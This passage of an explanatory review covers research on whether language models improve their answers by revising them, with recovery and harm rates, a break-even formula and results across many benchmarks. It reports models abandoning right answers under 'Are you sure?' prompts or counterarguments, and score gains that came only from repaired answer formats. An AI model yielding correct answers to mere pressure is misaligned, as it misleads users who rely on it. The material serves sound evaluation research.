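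The researchers also simulated imperfect error-finders. On most of the puzzles, once the finder located about 60% to 70% of errors correctly, correction fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. GPT-4's overall accuracy at finding errors was below that level. A small model they trained to find errors beat PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles but did not reach that level either.

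### When self-correction worked

By 2024, some studies had reported that self-correction worked and others that it failed. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed papers up to May of that year and found that many of the successes depended on answer keys or weak first prompts. In general tasks, they found no major study in which a model reliably improved its best first answers using only feedback it had been prompted to produce.

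The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. A model asked to name politicians born in New York may list several wrong names, but it can then check each name as a separate, simpler question. Finding a way to make 24 from four given numbers takes some searching, but checking a proposed solution takes only simple arithmetic. Most everyday requests are not like this. For example, checking a plausible summary of a contract can be as hard as writing it.

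Reliable outside information also helped, but Kamoi and colleagues warn that some studies let the model search the web only when it revised its answer. A fair test of revision would let the model search before its first answer as well, because otherwise the gain may come from the search rather than the revision.

Models improved at self-correction when developers trained them on large collections of feedback and revisions, often more than 100,000 examples. Users can't do this from a chat window, but developers can do it before they release a model. In an addition to the survey, Kamoi and colleagues mention OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, whose training rewarded it for recognising and correcting its own mistakes.

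Huang's and Tyen's experiments came before such models, so they could not show how far that training would change recovery and harm rates. Huang and colleagues sensibly qualified their title with "Yet". The early results also varied widely between models. After two rounds of critique, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 25.5 points for Llama 2 and by 1.5 points for GPT-4-Turbo. More recent tests are also mixed, and Zhang's 2026 results include both losses and large gains.

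## What a second pass did to the answers of 29 models

Zhang gave 29 open-weight models one chance to revise each answer, with no new information, and compared the answers before and after. The models had up to 123 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and several were reasoning models. Zhang didn't use an answer key to choose which answers to revise, so the experiment avoids the flaw that inflated some earlier results.

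The models took three tests. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems from the earlier experiments. In Corr2Cause, the model is told which things tend to occur together and must judge whether a claim about causes follows. For instance, if A and B tend to occur together, it does not follow that A causes B. Three models lack results on one or two tests, which leaves 82 model-test pairs.

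| Test | Questions | Models | Accuracy rose | No change | Accuracy fell | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 28 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 1.7 points | 60.9 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 28 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 25.5 points | 12.1 points |
| Corr2Cause | 2,246 | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 27.6 points | 41.2 points |

Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 pairings and raised it in 38. The change was smaller than one point in more than half of the 82.

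Some of the largest changes may not reflect reasoning. Devstral 2, the largest model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, which is worse than random guessing. At least two-thirds of its right answers must have become either wrong or unreadable to the scoring program. Zhang does not report how many fell into each group.

On Corr2Cause, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both scored exactly 84.77% before and after revision, and some other models also got this score. Most likely, about 85% of the questions have the same answer and these models gave it every time. No model scored more than half a point above 84.77%. Qwen3-Coder's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% may therefore have come from giving the more common answer more often rather than from reasoning better about causes.

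### Why accurate models have more to lose

The formula from the first section explains how revision can repair many errors and still lower accuracy. With *p* for the initial accuracy, *r* for the recovery rate and *h* for the harm rate, it is:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*

Revision breaks even when the two terms are equal, so that (1 − *p*)*r* = *ph*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *r* = *p*(*r* + *h*), and therefore:

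break-even accuracy = *r* / (*r* + *h*)

Revision helps models that start below this accuracy and hurts those that start above it. In Zhang's results, one Llama model starts below it and another starts above.

| | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers preserved | 2,762 | 186 |
| Harmful flips | 159 | 44 |
| Recoveries | 122 | 381 |
| Persistent errors | 227 | 708 |
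| Initial accuracy | 89.3% | 17.4% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| Break-even accuracy | 86.5% | 64.6% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +25.5 points |

The 70B model corrected the same share of its wrong answers as the 8B model and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with only 349 wrong answers and 2,921 right ones. A model with the same starting accuracy (89.3%) but the 8B model's rates would have lost about 13 percentage points.

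Changing the answer to a yes-or-no question always turns a wrong answer right or a right one wrong, so a model that changed answers at random would have equal recovery and harm rates and would break even at 50% accuracy. The 70B model's changes were far from random, as it was over six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. But to break even at 89.3% accuracy, it needed to be more than eight times as likely.

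That requirement rises steeply with initial accuracy. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the recovery rate must be at least three times the harm rate when initial accuracy is 75%, and 19 times when it is 95%. A model that starts at 95% will lose accuracy if it changes more than about one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones, even if it corrects every error.

Reitich also applies this accounting to a 2023 result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K questions right at first and 183 after one round of self-critique. Only nine of the first answers were wrong, so the model corrected between zero and nine answers and changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones. Its recovery rate could have been anything from zero to 100%, which is why later researchers count how many answers change in each direction.

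*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if a model's chances of repairing and spoiling its answer to a question stay the same in every round of revision, its chance of being right moves towards the break-even point, *r* / (*r* + *h*), from above or below. If one pair of rates held for every question, the 8B Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K would approach 64.6%, and the 70B model's accuracy on BoolQ would fall towards 86.5%. But questions differ, and the errors that survive one revision are probably harder to repair. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five rounds and found that almost all of the new information came from the first.

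### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

A model can be good at keeping its right answers but bad at correcting its wrong ones, or the reverse. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the two abilities separately in 11 models by asking each question again after the model had answered.

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 72B changed 0.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 7.5% of its wrong answers. It rarely changed its answers, and its accuracy rose only from 95.7% to 95.9%. Llama 3 8B changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. Models from the same developer tended to behave similarly.

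On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest recovery rate of the 11 models but still became less accurate. It corrected 52.9% of its wrong answers and changed 18.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, which lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 77.4%.

Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on examples of revision. When every BoolQ example showed a wrong answer becoming right, the model learned to reverse whatever it had said. It corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of its right ones. When the examples also included right answers left unchanged, revision raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. Training can therefore improve a model's ability both to correct wrong answers and to keep right ones, which may partly explain why newer models respond differently when asked to check their work.

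There is some evidence that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked them to verify and correct their wrong solutions.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors | Repaired | Recovery rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 | 16.7% (6–35%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 | 29.1% (22–37%) |
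| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 | 26.8% (20–34%) |

Li suggests that strong models have few arithmetic slips left to repair, so a larger share of their errors comes from misunderstanding the problem. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. The explanation is plausible, but the models classified their own mistakes, DeepSeek's recovery rate is based on five repaired answers, and the intervals overlap widely. Because the models revised only wrong answers, the experiment also can't show how often revision makes correct answers wrong.

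The results from Yang and colleagues allow a rough check of whether stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors, because they include a weaker and a stronger model from each of four developers. On GSM8K, the stronger model repaired a smaller share in three of the four pairs. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it repaired a larger share in three of the four. The pattern may therefore hold for school mathematics, but it isn't a general rule. An accurate model can also lose accuracy from revision even when it repairs the same share of its errors as a weaker one, as happened with the two Llama models, whose recovery rates were identical.

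### How the wording shifts the balance

Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, applying each prompt to the same first answers. In the neutral prompt, Zhang asked for a quick double-check and added, "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question." In two others, Zhang urged the model more strongly to keep its answer, and in the last two, to switch if its earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

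All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. The more forcefully a prompt encouraged switching, the more harmful flips and recoveries it produced, but harmful flips increased more. The break-even formula predicts this for a test on which most first answers are right. The two prompts that urged models to keep their answers also did worse than the neutral one. The reason for this is less clear, and because Zhang gives no margins of error for the comparison, the difference may be due to chance.

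Yang and colleagues tested wording that is closer to what a chatbot user might type. They compared three follow-ups to Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, MMLU and BoolQ, with these average results:

| Follow-up | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 9.1% | 29.3% |
| "I think your answer is likely to be correct", with a request to refine it | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again." | 32.2% | 48.7% |

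"Are you sure?" corrected the most wrong answers but also turned by far the most right answers into wrong ones. Putting the rates for each test into the accuracy formula gives a loss of about two points on GSM8K, eight on MMLU and five on BoolQ. Repeating the test question instead produced gains of about seven, two and three points. These results come from one small model from 2024, and the wording may affect current chatbots less. Still, the model abandoned nearly a third of its right answers, even though being asked "Are you sure?" was no evidence that they were wrong.

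Material that a user adds to the request can do similar damage. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own short programs, all of which already passed their tests. The revision broke 28 of them, or 100 when the prompt also included material on the same task from another model, Mistral. Because no program needed fixing, the experiment could only measure harm, but it is a reason for caution about pasting one chatbot's answer into another and asking for a revision.

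### Gains that come from a readable answer

A test score depends on both the answers and the program that reads them. Suppose a model works out that the coat costs £75 but reaches its length limit before it states the price in the required form. The program finds no answer and marks the question wrong. If the model then states £75 in its revision, the score rises as if the model had corrected an error, although it had already worked out that price the first time.

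Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much this matters, mainly in Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. They separated questions on which the program could read both answers from those on which it could read only one. On MMLU, the 9B model gained 14.5 points from revision, but only 0.7 of those points came from questions with two readable answers.

The same problem can make revision look harmful. With prompts that often led to cut-off replies, the 2B model lost 5.3 points on MMLU. After the researchers rewrote the prompts and raised the length limit, it gained 8.0 points. On questions where both answers were readable, the change was small both times (+0.4 and −2.3 points).

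A simpler request sometimes worked better than revision. Chen and colleagues took GSM8K replies in which the 4B model gave no readable answer, added the words "Therefore, my final answer is" and let the model continue. The model then gave the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% after a full revision.

Counting only questions with two readable answers could miss some real corrections. The researchers therefore kept the text of both answers but forced the model to end each with a valid choice. With this change, the 9B model's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Format repair explains most of the original gain, but the remaining 5.3 points could include real improvement or an effect of the forced ending.

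Some changes did reflect a different answer. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, nearly all of the 4B model's 3.3-point gain came from questions where both the first and second answers were readable. The two smallest models often changed readable answers too, which lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, gained between 8 and 27.5 points on various tests, but had no net gain on questions where both answers were readable. Between 22% and 49% of their first answers were unreadable, so those tests are a poor guide to normal use.

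A person can usually read an answer in any format, so gains of this kind matter little in a chat unless the first reply stopped before reaching an answer.

Format repair may have affected Zhang's results, because unreadable answers count as wrong there too. For two of the GSM8K runs, complete records show at most 18 unreadable answers out of 1,319, too few to matter much. There is no such count for Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the 25.5-point gain.

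Llama 3.1 8B's low starting score, 17.4% on GSM8K, is another reason for doubt. On the same test, Qwen2.5 7B started at 21.7% in Zhang's experiment and 91.9% in the one by Yang and colleagues. That gap probably comes from differences in how the experimenters asked for and scored the first answer. Much of Llama's gain may therefore be recovery from a poor first attempt that a better prompt would have avoided.

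### Predicting when a revision will help

If revision repairs some answers and spoils others, one remedy is to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained programs called gates to select those answers from the first answer alone, using features such as the model's confidence, the length of the reply and whether the answer was in the right format. The gates were trained on questions with known answers but had no answer key when in use.

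| Model and test | Keep every first answer | Revise every answer | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 10.2% | 3.9% | 9.6% |

For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, the gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. For Llama 3.1 8B it added almost nothing to the gain from revision, and for Qwen3-Coder it erased the whole gain. Among models with a working gate, the gate beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, but in only five of 28 on GSM8K and five of 25 on Corr2Cause. The median improvement over the first answers was half a point or less on each test.

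Part of the difficulty is that a model may be unsure of an answer and still get it wrong the second time, so finding the doubtful answers doesn't identify the ones it can fix. Reitich looked for clues in the questions instead, in a related experiment where one model chose between two answers from another. The experiment considered six features of GSM8K problems, such as length and how many numbers they contained. The number of sentences was the most useful feature, but it predicted little.

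Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because of gaps in the records. For many of the results, nobody has confirmed which version of the gate produced the score, or that the gate was tested on different questions from those used to build it. If the questions overlapped, the scores are too high.

The records also raise doubts about the revisions themselves. In the main results, Llama 3.1 70B's score on GSM8K rises from 35.5% to 36.1%, but in a separate set of plots it falls from about 35.5% to 8.3%. Zhang relies on the main results but could not establish how the two runs are related.

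The procedure also varied between models. Olmo 3 7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. This was partly because the program kept the first answer by default in 432 cases where the model had not clearly chosen to keep or change it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31, but about half of its first attempts reached the length limit before the reasoning had finished. The break-even calculations still hold for the recorded counts, but the differences between models may be due as much to the procedure as to the models.

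### A review by newer commercial models

Zhang tested no leading commercial models. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them in November 2026, all GPT, Grok or Gemini models, on a specialised engineering task. The models had to choose the fastest of four designs for a system that runs a language model. They could consult a simulator that predicts each design's performance, but the researchers had introduced a flaw into it. In half of the 58 problems, the simulator still favoured the fastest design. In the other half, the flaw made it favour a slower one.

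After the first choice, a second message asked the model to review it and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered. Each model attempted every problem three times, making 174 choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors, a gain of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a gain of one point. Both models changed a similar number of choices, so a user watching them revise could hardly have told how much the results differed.

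During the review, the models could rethink their answers, but they could also open files they had skipped the first time, and the message pointed them towards the simulator's flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered part of the simulator's code in 80% of conversations, but in only 4% did it do so before the review. Some of its improvement may therefore come from reading evidence that was available all along. If a model can open files or search, asking it for a review can help simply because it then does work it had left out.

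Across the 13 models, about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the simulator's flaw still chose the wrong design. Some rejected a recommendation that the flaw had not affected. A user who reads such a critique would see a real flaw described correctly, but could still end up with a worse answer.

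## Which tasks gain from self-critique: a test on six benchmarks

How much a model gains from criticising its own work depends partly on how easy its answers are to check. In June 2026, Elroy Stav and three colleagues tested this with five models and six benchmarks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The models revised their answers without tools or hints.

One benchmark contained 234 satisfiability (SAT) logic puzzles. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) mixes 23 kinds of difficult task, from arithmetic to film recommendations. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level academic questions, and the team used 200 multiple-choice questions from it. The other three benchmarks were the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

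For the puzzles and games, the model received a single follow-up message asking it to check its answer and replace it if necessary. For BBEH and HLE, the model wrote a critique, then revised its answer in a separate step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after revision.

| Model | SAT puzzles | BBEH, short answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
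| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The Gemini Pro row covers two models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the experiment, so the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE, Wordle and Hangman.

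All five models made statistically significant gains on the logic puzzles and on BBEH's short-answer questions. Only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so on the multiple-choice questions from BBEH and HLE.

### Checking an answer and finding one

A SAT puzzle is a list of rules about things that can be true or false. The solver has to find a combination that satisfies every rule. Here is a small one about who comes to dinner:

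1. Ana or Ben comes, or both do.
2. If Ana comes, Cara comes.
3. Cara and Dev do not both come.
4. If Ben comes, Dev comes.
5. Ana or Cara comes, or both do.

Suppose a model proposes Ben and Dev. Rules 1 to 4 hold, but rule 5 fails because neither Ana nor Cara is on the list. Checking this takes five short steps and no knowledge beyond the puzzle. Repairing the list is harder, because adding Cara satisfies rule 5 but breaks rule 3, and removing Dev then breaks rule 4. The only list that works is Ana and Cara.

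With four guests, there are 16 possible lists. A sample puzzle from the experiment has 40 rules and 19 variables, which allow 524,288 combinations, but checking any one of them takes only 40 short steps. A good solver doesn't need to try every combination, but checking an answer is still much easier than finding one.

A right solution passes every check, so careful checking should not lead a model to change it. On the SAT puzzles, revision turned at most 2.1% of a model's answers from right to wrong, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini Pro. Stav and colleagues report that revision removed an average of 66% of a model's errors, ranging from 46% for Mistral Large to 100% for Gemini Pro, which had made only about seven. Because Mistral Large made the most errors, revision removed a smaller share of all the models' errors combined, about 57%.

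The wording of the follow-up probably helped, because it instructed the model to go through the rules one by one before giving a verdict. A user who asks "are you sure?" doesn't specify how to check.

A model has no such shortcut for checking a fact it recalls. If it gives the wrong year for a minor treaty, it can only draw on the same memory again. It may then give a different year, but nothing in the question shows which one is right.

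In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar division across nine tests. They had models judge answers as correct or incorrect, then calculated how much accuracy would rise if a system kept generating answers until the judge accepted one. The gains were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and SAT puzzles than on general knowledge and specialised science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. But when models judged their own answers, the gains were small on every kind of task.

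### Where revision spoiled right answers

Stav and colleagues count harmful flips as a share of all answers. The worst result by that measure was 13.25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH's multiple-choice questions. Only 35% of Claude's first answers were right, so it changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. The next table gives recovery and harm rates, calculated from the published figures, for Claude and for Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the experiment.

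| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5: wrong answers repaired | Claude Haiku 4.5: right answers spoiled | Gemini Pro: wrong answers repaired | Gemini Pro: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT puzzles | 74% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| BBEH, short answers | 14% | 24% | 9% | 0.5% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 20% | 38% | 25% | 3% |
| HLE | 12% | 77% | 16% | 27% |

On HLE, Claude got 22 of the 200 questions right at first and 27 after revision, but it got only five right both times. Many of the right answers in each round were probably lucky guesses, so the net gain of five questions is weak evidence that Claude corrected any mistakes.

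Gemini Pro gained only one to three points on these four tests. It had fewer errors to correct, and on BBEH's short-answer questions it corrected only 9% of them, compared with 24% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while it reasons.

Lu and colleagues found some support for this by searching models' answers for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers afterwards.

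### What predicted the gain

To find out which BBEH tasks benefited, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate all 23 kinds of task on how easy an answer is to check and how much reasoning it takes. The models' average gain had a correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. Film recommendation, which scored low on both ratings, lost 4.3 points. The pattern was weaker for individual models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation with ease of checking was only 0.13.

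The prompts may explain part of this. In the first BBEH prompt, the researchers asked for only a short answer or a letter, but in the revision prompt they let the model think step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from writing out the working, which helps most on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. On HLE, where the researchers had already asked for step-by-step reasoning in the first prompt, the gains were between 1.2 and 7 points.

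The answer format can matter too. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six mostly small models the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, the models changed their answers more often, mostly for the better in early rounds but increasingly for the worse in later ones. With options, they kept their right answers but rarely changed wrong ones. Not every model is this stable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a 38% harm rate on multiple-choice questions.

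### A game where almost any answer could be better

In the experiment's version of Codenames, the model sees six words, three targets and three decoys, and gives a one-word clue for the targets. A guesser then picks up to three words, gaining a point for each target and losing one for each decoy. In one game, the targets were "singer", "tattoo" and "long", and the decoys were "whiteboard", "rope" and "sole".

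When asked to review its clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The review prompt included an instruction to replace a clue that was "risky or weak". Most clues have some weakness, and the game has no rule for checking whether a clue is good enough.

Frequent changes do not always lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29. Claude also improved at Wordle, where it changed 30% of its guesses. Stav and colleagues therefore treat the Codenames result as a failure of one model on one task.

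The paper does not report whether Claude's loss was statistically significant, and small differences in these games can arise by chance. For example, Mistral Large's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though the model changed essentially none of its guesses.

### The same effort spent another way

The main objection to the experiment is that it compared revision only with a single first answer. Voting over several new attempts, or allowing a longer first attempt, might have been a better use of the same computing time. Stav and colleagues acknowledge leaving these comparisons for future work.

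For the SAT puzzles, the models' scores allow a rough comparison between revision and a second attempt. Suppose each model attempted every puzzle twice, and a simple program kept any solution that satisfied all the rules. Even if the two attempts were fully independent, Mistral Large would solve at most 57% of the puzzles. With revision, it solved 65%. The other four models' revised scores were within three points of their own upper limits. Revision on these puzzles was therefore roughly as good as a second attempt with a perfect checker, or better, although the revised replies may also have been longer. It remains unclear how revision compares with a second attempt on BBEH and HLE.

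CorrectBench, which Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, goes some way towards a fairer comparison. It covers 11 correction methods and includes a step-by-step prompt as an alternative. The researchers used about 100 questions from each of seven existing tests. These are some of the average scores across models, in per cent:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA |
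|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 86.5 | 75.1 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 92.0 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 78.0 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 81.8 | 85.5 | 81.1 |
| Chain-of-verification | 92.2 | 79.3 | 83.0 | 78.5 |

In chain-of-verification, the model writes questions that test its answer, answers them and then revises. On school mathematics (GSM8K), the step-by-step prompt did as well as either correction method, but on the harder problems in MATH, both correction methods did better. In a separate comparison of accuracy and token use on 150 MATH problems, chain-of-verification scored 75.0% and the step-by-step prompt scored 69.5%, a difference of about eight problems. Chain-of-verification used about 12% more tokens on average (2,019 versus 1,804).

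CorrectBench does not settle the objection, because it includes no method that takes a vote over independent answers. Its largest gains also look doubtful. Self-Refine raised the average on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA has four options per question, so the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing. That low score was probably due to a poor first prompt or a problem with reading the answers, rather than poor knowledge of science.

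Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain little from extra correction, but their evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, stayed close to its original score on most tests, while the smaller QwQ improved considerably on most of them.

### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model may fail to correct an error simply because the error is in its own reply. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by putting the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued.

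Tsui tested 14 open-source non-reasoning models. On school mathematics problems, they reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the user had made a mistake, but only 18.3% of the time when the mistake appeared to be their own. Averaged over three sets of questions, moving the mistake into the model's reply lowered the success rate by 64.5%. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot. The reduction was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

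Nobody asked the models to check anything, so these figures don't measure the effect of a user asking for a critique. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and a request to look for errors might have a similar effect.

The planted mistakes were also easier to correct than real ones. Even when Tsui presented three small models' own mistakes to them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

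The blind spot might still have affected Stav's results if the prompts had identified the answer as the model's own work. Instead, they described it as a "proposed solution" or another player's suggestion.

### A fresh conversation or another critic

Users can hide an answer's origin from the model by pasting it into a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

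Reviews in a fresh conversation found 27% of the planted errors. A single review with the whole history available found 28%, and a second review in the same conversation found 23%. The fresh reviews raised about three points per item that did not match a planted error, instead of four, though some of those points may have been valid.

On a combined score for errors found and false alarms, the fresh review clearly beat the second review in the same conversation, but did not significantly beat a single review in that conversation. Song originally reported a clear advantage over both, but narrowed the claim after failing to verify the records of one run. Even the best reviews missed nearly three-quarters of the errors.

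Using a different model to check answers may help more than self-critique. Lu and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, and that judges from another model family produced the largest gains. Strong reasoning models judged their own answers poorly but judged answers from other families well. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters, and they accepted or rejected answers rather than writing critiques for a user.

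In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) had one instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft recommendations on 500 insurance cases. A second instance acted as a sceptical reviewer and checked every stated fact against the application and the insurer's guidelines. After revision, accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, and the rate of unsupported claims fell from 11.3% to 3.8%. Median processing time rose from 15 to 20 minutes. Roy and Singh did not test a reviewer without the documents, so the gain may come from comparing the draft with its sources rather than from having a separate reviewer.

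### Outside feedback and training

CorrectBench compares unaided revision with search-assisted revision more directly. On its three hardest tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers with chain-of-verification but made 7.5% of its right answers wrong. With RARR, a method that searches for evidence and edits the answer to match it, the model corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy when initial accuracy is above about 84% with chain-of-verification, or about 91% with RARR. However, the model gave its first answers without search, which may account for part of RARR's benefit.

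Developers can also train a model to revise its answers. SCoRe, by Kumar and colleagues, teaches correction over several turns through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, S²R, by Ma and colleagues, also trains the model to check its answers.

Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B in a simpler way, on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. When a mistake was planted in the model's own reply to a school mathematics problem, its success rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. When the mistake was the user's, the rate fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Tsui reports that training reduced the blind spot by 76%, but part of that reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's mistakes.

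### Evidence from the newest models

Few published tests of revision cover the leading models of late 2026. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included some of them but tested external feedback rather than self-critique. The 19 models had to write texts that met strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining fault, including how many words to add or remove. The models could revise up to eight times.

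GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, counting first drafts that needed no revision. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, met them in 17.4%. Size did not fully explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B met them in 75.8% of cases and the much larger Qwen3 32B in 56.0%. Jiang and colleagues also deleted the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its list of faults, but this did not reliably improve the final result.

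The leading models could therefore correct almost every fault the program listed. In the engineering test with the flawed simulator, where no program listed the faults, GPT-5.6 Sol's review also introduced new errors.

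## What models do when given an argument against their answer

A user who doubts a model's answer can argue against it, or paste in an argument from a website or another chatbot. They can also ask the model for a counterargument and then ask which side is right. In each case, the model has to respond to an argument that may be bad.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give up right answers when shown an argument against them. They took 2,052 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and had each model write arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options. In a fresh session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of these arguments, introduced with the words "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct", and asked again. They did not tell the model that it was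 wrong or that a user disagreed.

In a second version, they added a note that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Abandoned when told the argument was its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
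| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The note raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 points on average. This matters when a user asks a chatbot for the best case against its answer and then asks it to decide, because the model wrote the counterargument itself.

Whether a model changed its answer depended much more on the model than on the argument it received. On average across models, one-sentence arguments worked about as well as ten-sentence ones. When the researchers swapped arguments between models, which model was challenged explained 77% of the variation in the results, and which model wrote the argument explained 12%. They also selected, for each question, the argument that had changed the most models' answers. With these arguments, Qwen3.5 9B changed its answer 69% of the time, up from 46%, but the rate for GPT-5.1 barely changed. A model's willingness to write bad arguments poorly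 predicted whether it would resist them. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write 41% of the arguments, but changed its answer in response to almost all of those it received.

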